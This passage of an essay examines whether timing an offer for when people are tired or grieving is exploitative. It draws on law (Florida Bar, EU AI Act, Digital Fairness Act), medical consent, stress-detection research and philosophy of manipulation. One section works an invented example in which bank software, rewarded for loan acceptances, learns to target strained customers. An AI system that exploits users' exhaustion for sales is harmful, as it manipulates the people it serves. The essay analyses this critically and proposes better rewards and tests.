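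The majority accepted two interests, the privacy of injured and grieving people and the reputation of lawyers. It relied on a two-year study by the Florida Bar. Lawyers in the state were sending 700,000 letters a year, 40% of them to accident victims or survivors. In a survey, 54% of the public said that contacting people about accidents violated their privacy. In a Bar sample of people who had received lawyers' advertising by post, 45% thought such letters were designed to take advantage of "gullible or unstable people", and 27% thought less of the legal profession and the courts as a result. Many people had also complained, including a man whose mother received a lawyer's letter three days after his father's funeral.

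These figures show that many people disliked the letters, but not that grief led anyone to hire the wrong lawyer or to hire one too soon. The 45% were giving an opinion about what the letters were for, and nobody tested whether victims who received letters early chose worse than those who received them late. The majority didn't need such a test, because in its view the letter's arrival was itself the harm. The decision is therefore a weaker precedent for critics of Mara's bank than it first appears. It supports a rule against disturbing people at a bad time, which would apply to Chance as much as to Exploiting if the bank knew whom it was disturbing. In Chance the bank didn't know, and the majority did distinguish a letter aimed at victims from one sent to everyone, because only the sender of the targeted letter knowingly intrudes on them.

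In his dissent, Justice Anthony Kennedy found that only two pages of the Bar's summary described a study of how Floridians felt about such letters, and they gave few details of the samples or methods. More importantly, he argued that victims often need a lawyer most in the first thirty days. Someone has to find witnesses and preserve evidence, while the other side's insurers are free to visit and offer a settlement. He said the rule would hurt people who don't know that they have a claim or that time is short. He thought the state could rely on clients' dislike of pushy lawyers and on Florida's rule letting clients cancel certain contracts with lawyers within a set time.

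The majority replied that victims could find lawyers through television, billboards and the telephone directory, and that nobody had shown a case in which the thirty days caused the harm Kennedy described. This is a fair point about the evidence, though victims who never learned they had a claim would be hard to find. Kennedy's complaint about insurers seems stronger. A rule that restricts only one side may leave a grieving person with worse advice than no rule at all. American federal law avoids this problem by barring both lawyers and potential defendants from making unsolicited approaches about a claim in the 45 days after a plane crash.

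### Consent in labour and before surgery

Doctors often can't wait for a patient to recover before they ask for a decision, because the condition they have to treat is what puts her under strain. English law therefore makes it hard to disregard what a patient under strain says. In *Re MB* (1997), a pregnant woman agreed to a caesarean but panicked at the anaesthetist's needle. The Court of Appeal said that confusion, shock, fatigue, pain or drugs can remove a person's capacity, but only if they leave her unable to decide at all. It found that fear had left this woman unable to decide. Most women in labour are in pain and exhausted but still well able to decide, so their consent and their refusals both count.

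The practical answer is to have as much of the conversation as possible earlier. A midwife can explain epidurals and emergency caesareans during pregnancy, so that in labour the woman has to recall and confirm what she was told instead of hearing it for the first time. This resembles Mara's arrangement with her budgeting app, except that the woman can change her mind during labour and the staff have to respect it. She may have planned to refuse an epidural before she knew what the pain was like, and being in pain when she later asks for one does not obviously make the request less her own.

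Doctors have less excuse for poor timing when surgery is planned. In *Thefaut v Johnston* (2017), an English High Court judge criticised the idea of explaining the risks of an elective operation for the first time on the day. By then the surgeon is in a hurry and the patient has prepared herself to go ahead, so both find it hard to stop. Even if everything the surgeon says about the risks is accurate and the patient hears it all, she gets the information too late to make much use of it.

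### The teachable moment

Doctors also deliberately approach patients under strain. A teachable moment is an event, such as a diagnosis or an emergency department visit, that makes people more willing to change a habit. Advising a smoker to quit just after his heart attack looks rather like Exploiting, since the doctor expects him to be easier to persuade while he is frightened.

In the COSTED trial, which Ian Pope and colleagues published in 2024, staff in six British emergency departments approached 972 adult smokers who were patients or accompanying one. Half received brief advice, an electronic cigarette with instructions and a referral to a stop-smoking service. The others received only written details of such services. Six months later, breath tests confirmed that 7.2% of the first group had stopped smoking, compared with 4.1% of the second.

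So the help worked for about three more people in every hundred. But we can't tell from the trial whether the timing helped, because staff approached both groups in an emergency department. To find out, researchers would have to offer the same help to similar smokers on an ordinary day. The visit may have mattered mainly because it put smokers and advisers in the same building with time to talk.

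The ethical case for advising a smoker to quit right after a heart attack holds even if the timing makes only a small difference. He is in danger if he goes on smoking, and he may not see a doctor again for months. His fear also fits the facts, because it draws his attention to a risk he would have good reason to think about on any day, whereas Mara's frustration gives her no reason to borrow. And quitting needs his cooperation for months, so a doctor gains little from an agreement the patient regrets the next morning.

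This case has limits. A smoker learns nothing new about his lungs from a broken wrist, so a doctor who raises smoking then is doing so because the visit is convenient. That seems harmless if she asks whether he wants to discuss it. A doctor who used a frightening diagnosis to get a patient to sign quickly for an expensive, optional scan would be acting much more like Mara's bank, even if she described the scan accurately.

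### Asking bereaved families about organ donation

Families asked about organ donation are often in severe grief, but they can't take a month to recover before deciding, because the organs would no longer be usable. In a 2011 guideline, England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence tells staff to let relatives take in that death is inevitable, or has happened, before anyone mentions donation. It also tells them to discuss the death and the donation privately, and at different times unless the family brings the two together.

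The guideline requires only that the family understand what has happened, because they can't decide anything about it until they do. It doesn't require staff to wait until the family is calm, since there is no such time. Several American studies from the 1990s found that families agreed to donation more often when staff separated the request from the news of the death. The studies weren't randomised, and staff who timed the request carefully may also have handled the rest of the conversation better. If the finding is right, though, hospitals that want more donors have a reason to wait, whereas a bank that sells more loans to worn-out people has a reason not to.

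A hospital that didn't mention donation, to spare the family, would also take a decision away from them. Some relatives know that the dead person wanted to donate, and others later find comfort in having agreed. The bank in Needed is in a similar position, although a £40 fee is trivial by comparison.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union has tried to regulate manipulation itself. Article 5 of its AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, contains three relevant bans. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) covers those that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour, or aims to, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5(1)(f) prohibits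 systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.

The EU AI Act's list of vulnerabilities doesn't include grief or tiredness. The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices (2025) extend the list a little by accepting that some passing circumstances, such as temporary unemployment or heavy debt, can count as a social or economic situation. But they exclude states that anyone might experience, such as "grievances" and loneliness. If "grievances" here means distress like that caused by grief, this leaves out most of what counts as strain. The guidelines add that exploiting such states may still fall under the ban on manipulative techniques, which they say often exploit situational factors that make people easier to influence.

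If Mara's bank operated in the EU and used AI to time its offers, a regulator could argue that her debts bring her under Article 5(1)(b), or that the timing is a manipulative technique under Article 5(1)(a). Either argument would probably fail because paying £24 for a loan is unlikely to count as significant harm, though a long series of loans might. The bans improve on most philosophical definitions by covering a system's effects as well as its objectives. A bank in the Learned version couldn't escape them simply by showing that nobody had intended to harm tired customers.

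The ban on inferring emotions wouldn't help Mara, because she is neither at work nor in education. It also covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, and under the Act's recitals fatigue is a physical state, not an emotion. The ban therefore doesn't cover software that guesses from a failed payment that a customer is upset.

### The Digital Fairness Act

EU consumer law fits the bank's conduct better. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 forbids aggressive selling. Courts decide whether a practice is aggressive partly by considering, among other things, whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. Someone who sells expensive coffins to a new widow closely matches this description. A failed payment is less clearly serious enough, and the seller must also harass, coerce or use a position of power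 to pressure the customer.

The Commission wants to replace this directive with a Digital Fairness Act. In its consultation, it asked whether the law should stop traders from targeting temporary vulnerabilities, and the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* gives grief and financial stress as examples of states that companies can now detect. The Commission published its proposal on 11 November 2026. The European Parliament and the Council will now discuss it (Cyprus Mail, *EU to ban misleading online sales tactics and subscription traps*, 2026) and may change it. Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) says there is no timetable. Before the text appeared, Legal 500's *Inside The EU's Planned Digital Fairness Act* (2026) estimated that the Act would not be in force before the end of 2028.

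The proposal's general test could cover strain. According to Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to distort the economic behaviour of an average consumer. If a practice mainly affects people who are vulnerable, including because of personal circumstances, and the trader could reasonably foresee this, the test instead considers the average member of that group. A regulator could then ask how an average customer responds just after a third failed payment, rather than at a calmer time. The proposal also treats accurate information as misleading if it is likely to deceive, which might apply if the late hour made Mara think the offer was urgent.

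The more specific rules fit Mara's case less well. A&O Shearman's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes a ban on advertising that uses profiles built from sensitive personal data or targets people the trader knows are minors. Another rule would forbid prices based on profiling where they are likely to harm vulnerable consumers, but Mara's bank could charge everyone the same £24. Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) explains that adults would also be able to switch off notifications "unconnected to the consumer's own activity", but the bank could say its offer responded to something Mara had just done.

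### Urgency, need, advice and time to withdraw

Judges and regulators can rarely tell what a sender was thinking or how tired the recipient was, so most of these rules depend on things they can check: whether the matter could wait, whether the recipient needed what the sender offered, whether she could ask somebody else first, and whether she could still get out of the decision afterwards. The table applies these questions to some of the approaches described above and to two versions of the loan case, assuming that Mara's loan comes under British consumer credit law.

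| Approach | What waiting would cost | Need | Other advice | Getting out afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odorizzi's resignation | little, for a day or two | the district's more than his | officials said there was no time | only by going to court |
| Early letter to an accident victim | possibly lost evidence | often real | other lawyers, family | Florida let clients cancel some contracts |
| Emergency caesarean | possibly a life | urgent | midwife, partner | none |
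| Organ donation | the chance to donate | other patients' | specialist nurse, relatives | until the operation |
| Loan in Exploiting | nothing | uncertain | probably nobody until morning | 14 days |
| Loan in Needed | £40 | real | probably nobody until morning | 14 days |

Urgency is the most important factor in separating acceptable approaches from objectionable ones, but it has to come from the situation, not the sender. Odorizzi's superiors told him he had to decide at once, but only their own threat made that true. The same would apply to a lender who let a true offer expire at midnight for no reason.

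A person's need can justify telling them about an option immediately without justifying a request for an immediate answer. Kennedy was right that an accident victim may need to hear within days that evidence disappears, but she doesn't have to sign a contract to learn that. If the matter can wait, it can be fair to tell her that night and let her answer the next day.

It is easy to overlook how the timing of an offer limits access to other advice. Mara has read in the bank's offer that she could ask the electricity company for instalments, but at 23:40 she can't find out whether that option is really available. The company's phone line is probably closed, and most of her friends are asleep. In the U.S. Supreme Court's comparison, someone who seeks out a lawyer has chosen when to do so and has had a chance to talk to family or friends first. The bank chose when to approach Mara, at an hour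 when she had little chance to consult anyone.

A cooling-off period is a set time in which someone has a legal right to cancel a contract without giving a reason. In 1972 the US Federal Trade Commission introduced a cooling-off period of three working days for most door-to-door sales. A consumer group had complained that a seller on the doorstep takes away the buyer's choice of "when, where, and how he will present himself to the market-place". Buyers in the EU have fourteen days to withdraw from most purchases made online or on the doorstep, and borrowers in Britain have the same period for most consumer loans.

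Such rights have a great advantage over bans on timing, because nobody has to decide who was strained or why the seller wrote when he did. Mara could cancel in Chance as easily as in Exploiting, and a calm customer would lose nothing. The rights also reduce what a seller gains by choosing a bad moment, but only if buyers use them, and often they don't. When the law professor Jeff Sovern surveyed American sellers for an article published in 2014, most said that buyers rarely cancelled.

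They also work less well for money than for goods. A buyer can send back an unopened vacuum cleaner, but Mara will probably have paid the electricity company by 23:45. To withdraw from the loan, she has to return the whole £200 within thirty days, plus interest for the time she had it. If the £24 builds up evenly, cancelling at noon would cost her only 80p for the night, but she borrowed because she was short of money and can't return the £200 once she has spent it. A pause before the bank pays out would protect her better than a right to cancel afterwards, though in Needed even a half-hour pause would cost her the £40.

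## How adaptive systems detect strain and choose when to speak

Software can try to estimate how tired someone is while she is still deciding whether to sign a contract, which a court can rarely establish afterward. Mara's bank has only a failed payment and the time of day to go on. A more elaborate adaptive system collects signals from a person's devices, uses them to estimate her state, applies a rule for when to send a message, and adjusts the rule according to how people respond. A system that helps people and one that exploits them can use the same signals and the same estimate, but they differ mainly in which responses count as success.

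### Signals of strain

Some signs of strain come from ordinary use of a phone or computer, such as typing speed, corrections, pauses and mouse movements. *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (2026) cites a review of 76 studies which found that keystroke timing and similar measures can track mental effort in real time, without a questionnaire. Touchscreens add the speed and area of finger strokes, which, according to *Stress Tracker*, helped one team tell frustrated players of an iPod game from relaxed ones. A chatbot can also use a person's wording, such as repeated requests for reassurance, and a voice assistant can use tone and hesitations.

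Other signals come from the body. *Physiological and Behavioral Modeling of Stress and Cognitive Load* (2026) lists eye movements, heart rate and skin conductance, which rises when people sweat, and notes that people find such signals hard to mask. A sender with access to them can therefore detect strain that Mara might hide from a salesman by putting on a brave face.

All of these signals can have causes other than strain. A heart beats faster on the stairs, and people type slowly when they are holding a baby. This makes research on mouse movements hard to interpret. In a seven-week study of office workers, *Computer Mouse Movements as an Indicator of Work Stress* found that the balance between speed and accuracy in people's movements shifted when they were stressed. But *Tracking stress via the computer mouse*, an online experiment that put some participants under more stress than others,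 found no clear relationship. Harder tasks may have caused both the stress and the altered movements in the office. However, the experiment made people only slightly more stressed, so it might have missed an effect that appears under greater stress.

### Detection in daily life

Laboratory results are weak evidence of how well software can recognise strain at home. *Machine Learning Frameworks for Wearable-Based Stress Modeling in Naturalistic Settings* (Sharma, Janakiraman and Chen, 2026) reviews 34 studies that used wearable devices to detect or predict stress in everyday life. The usual measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of real cases that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. For example, a detector in one study of university students caught 91% of stressed minutes, but only 57% of its alarms were correct, giving an F1 score of 0.70. Across the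 studies that reported F1 scores, the best scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.90.

Some of the higher scores may be inflated. Sharma and colleagues found possible data leakage in 13 of the 28 studies where it could arise, typically because the same people's data may have gone into both training and testing the model. A model trained on Ann's data from Monday and tested on her data from Tuesday may do well because it has learned what is normal for Ann, and then fail with a stranger.

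Reported accuracy in detecting stress varies widely even within one dataset, SWEET, which followed about a thousand office staff for five days. One team in the review sorted people's stress into three levels and got 42% right, where random guessing would get 33%. Another team, described in *An Overview of Stress Analysis Based on Physiological Signals*, used data from 240 of the participants and reported 98.98% accuracy for three levels. The sensors were the same, so the gap probably reflects how the teams prepared the data and tested their models more than how detectable stress is.

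Most of the models in the review also estimated stress for a whole day or working shift. Such an estimate could help an employer find out whether a ward is overworked, but it is no use to a sender choosing the right minute to send a message.

A more careful test had discouraging results. In *Take it Personally*, Kunc, Kazienko and Saganowski (2026) tried to detect intense emotion from a smartwatch's pulse sensor. They tested their models on 24 people, who wore the watch in daily life and answered about 3,000 times whether they had felt an intense emotion a few minutes earlier. When a model had no earlier data from the person being tested, the best score (the average of the F1 scores for "intense" and "not intense") was 0.48, compared with 0.46 for random guessing. The same method scored 0.88 at telling whether people were moving or still, so the sensor itself worked well enough.

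Training a separate model on each person's own earlier answers raised the score to 0.54, against 0.49 for guessing. On this evidence, a company that has followed a customer for weeks has only a small advantage over one that has just met her. The researchers had excluded people with heart disease, mental disorders or a high body mass index, whose readings are harder to interpret, so the method might do even worse with the general public. But using an earlier detector from the same project to time the questionnaire produced over 37% more reports about emotions than random timing did.

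Psychological stress, the kind Mara feels, may be especially hard to detect. *Differentiating Physical and Psychological Stress Using Wearable Physiological Signals and Salivary Cortisol* (2026) describes software that sorted readings into five states, including rest and two kinds of stress. It recognised 83% of physical stress episodes but only half of the psychological ones, and mistook the other half for rest. Adding measurements of cortisol, a stress hormone, from saliva raised overall accuracy from 78% to 94%, but banks don't have these measurements for their customers.

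A lender would therefore learn little about Mara from her pulse. The bank already knows about her third failed payment and the late hour, which may well be better clues because they describe her circumstances.

### Help at the right moment

Health researchers use the same kind of system to help people. A just-in-time adaptive intervention is a program, usually on a phone, that offers support when a person needs it and can use it. Its designers call a person vulnerable when she is at heightened risk of a particular bad outcome, such as smoking again after quitting, and receptive when she is able and willing to take in the support and act on it.

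Suppose a man who has just quit smoking is most tempted on his drive home, when he passes the shop where he used to buy cigarettes. He is vulnerable then, but he can't safely read a message. So the program might send him a suggestion at ten to five if he has reported a craving that day and his phone shows that he is still at work. Its designers would check whether he bought cigarettes that evening and whether he was still not smoking six months later.

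The bank in Exploiting also looks for moments of vulnerability, but the bad outcome Mara risks at 23:40 is taking a loan she doesn't need, one that the bank itself is offering. The bank wants her to be willing to tap the screen but would rather she weren't quite able to take in the line about instalments, so it hopes she won't be receptive in the health researchers' sense.

Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026), in *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, tested how much the timing of help matters. They gave 32 people a survey with factual questions, such as how a turbocharger works, and measured their skin conductance and mouse movements. A model fitted to each person estimated whether they were struggling. If the estimate crossed a threshold, a large language model offered to clarify the question or explain a term. The threshold adjusted to each person during the session, since a long pause may be a habit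 rather than a sign of trouble.

Every participant used three versions of the system. One shifted its help towards moments when the participant seemed to need it, another shifted it away from those moments, and the third shifted it at random. Well-timed help raised the share of correct answers from 41% to 62%. It also reduced the share of moments when people needed help but the system missed it, from 50.9% to 22.9%. Participants accepted the well-timed help most often and rated that version as more efficient, dependable and benevolent.

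This is a small study of people wearing sensors in a quiet setting, but it gives a good reason not to simply wait until people ask for help. Liu and colleagues point out that often fewer than 10% of people use the optional explanations in a survey, and that they may already have misunderstood the question by the time a system reacts. Someone who has misread a question doesn't know she needs help with it, and Mara might similarly not think to ask about instalments.

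A tutoring program that responds to confusion or frustration has a harder decision to make. A confused student may be about to work the problem out, and help that comes too early takes away her chance to do so. A frustrated student may be about to give up. The program might therefore leave the first student alone for another minute and offer the second a hint or an easier problem. Its designers also can't measure its success the way the survey system's designers could. Survey participants could read the explanation while they answered, so their better answers don't show that they learned anything. A tutor rewarded for correct answers on the spot would end up giving the answers away, so its designers would have to reward it for how well students do a week later without help.

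### What software learns from acceptances

An invented example shows how the choice of reward can lead software to target strained people without anyone intending it. A bank has 1,000 customers, and 100 of them are strained on a typical evening. Its detector flags 80 of the strained customers and 90 of the calm ones, a far better result than the smartwatch's. Strained customers accept a loan offer 10% of the time and calm customers 4% of the time. If everyone received the offer, the results would look like this.

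| Group | Strained | Calm | Acceptances | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 8 + 3.6 = 11.6 | 6.8% |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 2 + 32.4 = 34.4 | 4.1% |

The bank limits the software to 170 offers an evening, because customers who get too many messages switch them off. The software scores one point for each acceptance. It first divides its offers evenly between flagged and unflagged customers, then shifts them towards whichever group accepts more. Detecting the difference would usually take about 1,100 offers to each group, or about two weeks. After that, nearly all the offers go to flagged customers, and the bank gets 11.6 acceptances an evening, compared with 7.8 if it picked customers at random.

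This process can work without the software representing tiredness or anyone at the bank thinking about it. The flag could be called "segment 7". Even if the bank removed the detector, the software might find many of the same people from the time of day and their failed payments.

The bank could also truthfully say that most of the people it writes to are calm, since 90 of the 170 are. But if strained customers accept more often only because they are strained, 4.8 of the 11.6 acceptances would not have happened had everyone been calm. Without those, the flagged group would be no more profitable than the rest.

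A bad detector gives people some protection, but that protection disappears quickly as a bank grows. If the detector flagged half of the strained customers and half of the calm ones, both the flagged and unflagged groups would accept at 4.6%, and the software would have no difference to learn from. Suppose instead that it flagged 60% of strained customers and 50% of calm ones, which is barely better than guessing. Flagged customers would accept at 4.7% and the others at 4.5%. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 150,000 offers to each group, which a bank with millions of customers could send in a few evenings.

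### Changing the reward

Now suppose the bank rewards the software for how much better or worse off its customers are a month later. Assume that customers who would also have accepted when calm gain £10 each on average, perhaps by avoiding a late fee, and that those who accept only because of strain each lose the £24 charge. Of 100 strained customers, ten accept. Four gain £10 each and six lose £24 each, for a total loss of £104. Of 100 calm customers, four accept, for a total gain of £40.

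| Group | Effect on strained customers | Effect on calm customers | Total | Per offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | −£83.20 | +£36 | −£47.20 | −28p |
| Not flagged | −£20.80 | +£324 | +£303.20 | +37p |

With the same detector and the same offer, the software now learns to leave flagged customers alone.

If every strained customer faced a £40 fee at midnight, as Mara does in Needed, each loan would save £16. An offer to a flagged customer would then be worth 96p on average, and an offer to anyone else 43p. The software would rightly go back to writing to flagged customers. A reward for benefit therefore does better than a rule against contacting people under strain, because the rule would cost these customers money.

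The benefit of a loan is hard to measure. The bank learns of an acceptance within seconds, but the loan's effects take weeks to appear, and the bank would also have to estimate what the customer would have done without it. An easier measure would count an acceptance only if the customer says at noon the next day that she would take the same loan again. If strained customers answer at noon as calm ones would, both groups score 4%, and looking for strain doesn't raise the software's score. Customers would still get their money at once, because only the scoring would be delayed. The answers would be imperfect, since a rested person may forget how badly she wanted the evening to end, and many people wouldn't reply.

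A bank also has little reason to adopt either reward on its own. If the software could choose between messages, the results might show that flagged customers do best when reminded to ask for instalments, which earns the bank nothing.

### Whether anyone manipulates in Learned

Daniel Susser, in *Invisible Influence* (2019), calls systems like this adaptive choice architectures. A choice architecture is the setting in which someone chooses, including how the options look and when they appear. An ordinary cafeteria might put salad at eye level for everyone. Susser asks us to imagine one that rearranges itself for each person who walks in, which is roughly what apps now do. People rarely notice the rearranging because, once they are used to a device, they focus on what they are doing with it, much as someone hammering focuses on the nail.

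In Learned, this raises the question of who, if anyone, manipulates Mara. Even if software can't manipulate people because it has no intentions, a human being may have manipulated her. Marcia Baron, for instance, holds that intent combined with recklessness is enough. The managers who told the software to pursue acceptances intended customers to borrow, and may have been reckless about how the software got them to. Only a stricter view, on which the manipulator must mean to use the person's weakness, implies that nobody manipulated Mara.

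Another answer is that manipulation doesn't require intention. Allen Wood thinks that advertising as an institution, and even the free market, can manipulate people without any individual or group doing so, because what matters is the effect on their choices. In "Manipulative machines", a chapter of *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, edited by Jongepier and Klenk (2022), Jessica Pepp and colleagues find this too broad. They imagine Jane, who is superstitious about stepping on cracks in the pavement and mistakes a thin streak of mud for one. The mud gives her a false belief, a pointless desire and a needless fright, but it would be odd to say that it manipulated her. It would be just as odd to say that a stranger in a shop manipulated Daniel because she happened to look like his former partner and so made him want to drink again.

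To exclude such cases, Pepp and colleagues propose a necessary condition. Something manipulates a person by behaving in a certain way only if it behaves that way partly because doing so tends to influence her, or others like her, as it does. The mud fails this condition because Jane's fear of cracks has nothing to do with why it looks like one. An advertising algorithm meets it, since it shows people a particular advertisement because that advertisement is likely to make them click.

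This condition separates Learned from Chance without considering anyone's intentions. In Chance, the offer arrives at 23:40 because the servers are quiet, and it would arrive then even if tired people accepted less often. In Learned, it arrives at 23:40 because people accept more often at that hour. Learned meets the condition whether they do so because they are worn out or because they are short of money, but the influence is of a manipulative kind only if the reason is that they are worn out. The verdict on Learned therefore still depends on why people accept more often at that hour, but not on what anyone intended.

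Some people would rather keep intention in the definition and say that software manipulates only in a loose sense, as a thermometer "tells" us the temperature. Pepp and colleagues think talking this way can be useful because it prompts us to criticise the developers and consider how to regulate what they have built. But it can also draw attention away from the people who chose the algorithm's reward, as when a bank says "the algorithm did it".

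Pepp and colleagues lean instead towards asking what we want the concept of manipulation for. If we want it for finding and stopping things that repeatedly influence people in harmful ways, a concept that ignores intention works better. Regulators could then examine what a system does and why it keeps doing it, without having to prove what its makers were thinking. This is persuasive as a guide for regulators, though they can also write rules about effects without using the word "manipulation" at all. It is less helpful to Mara if she wants to know whether to be angry with someone, because then it still matters whether the bank planned to use her exhaustion or never looked.

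In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) tries to avoid the problem by asking what it is to be manipulated instead of what it is to manipulate. Klenk argues that someone's behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the relevant way. In *Othello*, Iago's scheming explains why Othello believes that his wife has betrayed him. If Iago turned out to be a robot, Klenk argues, the same thing would be wrong with Othello's belief. Technology can therefore leave people manipulated whether or not it has intentions.

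For Mara, the question is then whether there was an injustice. Her tiredness explains the loan equally well in Chance, where it seems to be only bad luck. If the injustice in Learned is that the bank let software profit from her exhaustion without checking, then the difference between the cases again depends on the people at the bank and their lack of care.

### The designers' lack of care

Klenk describes manipulation as carelessness about whether a method reveals reasons, and on that account the bank's lack of care is enough to make it a manipulator. In practice, it is hard to say who was careless. One employee wrote the software, another chose acceptances as the target, a third approved the budget of 170 offers, and a fourth was pleased with the monthly sales figures. Susser calls this the problem of many hands. When a large team builds a system, no member may feel responsible for what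 it does to people, although the team as a whole is still responsible.

Susser draws on Robert Goodin's principle that we have a special responsibility to protect other people's interests when they are vulnerable to our choices. He proposes three remedies. Designers should sometimes give up a smooth experience so that users can see how the system influences them. Companies should disclose what their systems are for and how they work. And the law should hold designers to a strict duty of care, requiring systems that "beyond any doubt advance users' interests".

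The first two remedies resemble the warning in Disclosed, and they have the same weakness if the explanation arrives when Mara is too tired to use it. The duty of care doesn't depend on her being alert, but "beyond any doubt" sets the standard too high. Almost any loan offer will harm some recipients, and so will some reminders to stop smoking. A more workable duty would require the bank to find out why its best sending times work, and to change the reward if they work because people are too worn out to refuse. In the invented example, one table comparing acceptances by strained and calm customers would have alerted the bank. A bank that had the data for such a table and never made one could hardly use ignorance as an excuse.

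### Vulnerability as a situation

Anyone building this care into a system must decide whom to protect. In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) discuss chatbots that talk like caring companions, and reject two common answers. One is to restrict certain conversations for everybody, which takes comfort away from lonely people who benefit from it. The other is to give special protection to listed groups, such as children and the elderly. But a person who isn't vulnerable in January may be vulnerable in March, after a diagnosis or a divorce. These groups also overlap, so it is unclear which rule applies to a grieving 78-year-old who lives alone with heart failure.

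They propose to look for vulnerable situations instead of vulnerable people. A situation consists of the user's condition, the content of the conversation, the pattern forming in the relationship, and the technical and institutional setting. They describe five kinds, distinguished by whether the risk is to a person's physical safety, emotional balance, beliefs, ability to decide for herself, or relationships with other people. Group membership still counts as background information. For children in particular, the most serious risks may leave no trace in the conversation, so waiting for signs of trouble would be a mistake.

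Few lists would include Mara, but her evening fits this description well. She is tired and short of money (her condition), the message is about borrowing (the content), and her payments keep failing, perhaps with an offer after each one (the pattern). She can borrow with one tap from a bank whose software scores acceptances (the setting). In response, a system could put the line about instalments first, or ask whether she wants to see the offer again in the morning.

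Xu and colleagues think a system can recognise such situations from what people say and do, without diagnosing anyone. This is more plausible in a long conversation, where a person may describe her troubles, than in a banking app. The detection results suggest that a system relying on sensors would miss many strained people and flag many calm ones. How much these errors matter depends on what the system does in response. A false alarm that only moves a line to the top of a message does a calm customer no harm, but one that stops her from borrowing may make her miss a deadline.

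A system that can recognise a customer's bad evenings to protect her can also be used to sell to her on those evenings. Xu and colleagues' idea that an assessment should expire with the situation would limit the danger, because a bank that deleted its estimates every morning couldn't compile a record of each customer's worst hours. The bank could also start with the setting, which it controls completely, and stop rewarding its software for every acceptance, which doesn't require detecting anything about Mara.

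## Testing whether the timing did the work

Mara's bank knows how many customers accept its late offers, but not how many accept because they are worn out. Customers whose payments have just failed also need money more than others do, which could also explain why they accept. To separate the effect of exhaustion from the effect of need, someone has to change only when people receive the offer.

### Randomising the delay

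For a group of people, the timing effect is

P(accept | strain) − P(accept | calm),

which is the share who accept an offer under strain minus the share who accept the same offer when calm. The two groups must be alike to begin with. A bank that compared customers whose payments had failed with customers whose payments had gone through would mostly be comparing people who are short of money with people who aren't. It should instead take everyone whose payment fails late at night and let chance decide who gets the offer at once and who gets it the next morning.

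Suppose the bank does this with 2,000 customers and gets these (invented) results.

| Offer arrives | People | Accept | Cancel within a day | Keep the loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 1,000 | 100 | 55 | 45 |
| Next morning | 1,000 | 40 | 6 | 34 |

The timing effect is 10% minus 4%, or 6 percentage points. Sending the offer at once produced 60 more acceptances, but only 11 more loans that lasted a day. If cancelling is free, the bank's extra income comes from those 11 loans, not all 60 acceptances.

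The figures also bear on Mara's complaint, although nobody can find out what she would have done in the morning. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, no more than about 40 of the 100 who accepted at once would also have accepted in the morning. If all we know about Mara is that she was one of those 100, the probability that the timing changed her answer is at least 60%. More generally, timing probably explains a given acceptance if strain at least doubles the acceptance rate. A rise from 20 to 22 in 100, roughly what the weaker results on depletion would imply, is far too small.

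With 1,000 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 11 lasting loans, in either direction, about one time in five, but it would almost never produce a gap of 60 acceptances. To reliably detect a real difference of 11 in 1,000, the bank would need nearly 5,000 people in each group.

A bank that already sends everyone offers at a bad moment can't object that the experiment does so deliberately, since the only change would be that half of them get their offers in the morning instead. An auditor could also look for accidents that had the same effect, such as a server failure that held back one night's offers.

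### What else a delay changes

At 23:40 Mara has the banking app open. By morning the offer may be one of fifteen notifications, and she might never read it. Some of the 60 extra acceptances could therefore occur because more people saw the message. The bank can control for this by showing the delayed offer when the customer next opens the app after eight o'clock.

A customer may keep a loan because cancelling takes effort or because she has already spent the money, so the 45 lasting loans aren't evidence of 45 considered decisions. If 11 of those customers kept the loan only because they had already paid the electricity company, and nobody in the morning group was in that position, the lasting effect disappears. A better measure would be the number of customers who say the next day that they would borrow again, which could also serve as the software's reward.

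Some offers also lose value when delayed, as the loan does in Needed. To allow for this, the bank could add the same sentence to both messages, promising to refund any late fee charged before the customer accepts. The offer would then be worth about the same at either time.

Even without a fee, some people in the morning group may have borrowed the money from relatives overnight. The bank can find the upper limit of this effect by counting how many people in that group paid the bill before the offer reached them. If 20 did, borrowing from relatives can explain at most 20 of the 60 missing acceptances.

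To help separate tiredness from impatience, the bank could run the same experiment on payments that fail at ten in the morning, again delaying half of the offers by about nine hours. If the delay reduces acceptances by 50 for the morning failures and by 60 for the night ones, most of the timing effect comes from reaching people soon after a failed payment, and the late hour adds little.

Some errors make the timing effect look too small. If only half of the customers were strained, an average effect of 6 points could mean 12 points on those who were and none on the rest. And a customer who lies awake worrying about money may be no calmer at breakfast, so the experiment would be comparing one strained state with another.

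### Cheap and expensive offers

A large timing effect doesn't show why people accepted. They might have wanted the money more at 23:40 or stopped weighing the offer. The distraction experiments of the 1970s suggest a way to tell which, because distracted students responded less to the difference between strong and weak arguments.

The bank can honestly vary the strength of its case by changing the price. In each group, it could offer half the customers the loan for £6 and the other half the same loan for £24. Both offers are true, but £6 is a better reason to borrow. The table shows acceptances per 1,000 people, with two possible results for the offers sent at once.

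| | £6 charge | £24 charge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next morning | 90 | 40 | 50 |
| At once, if people want the loan more | 150 | 100 | 50 |
| At once, if people have stopped comparing | 105 | 100 | 5 |

A bank that only looked at its £24 offers would see 100 acceptances in both the second and third rows. But customers in the second row still respond to the price, while those in the third barely respond to a fourfold difference in price.

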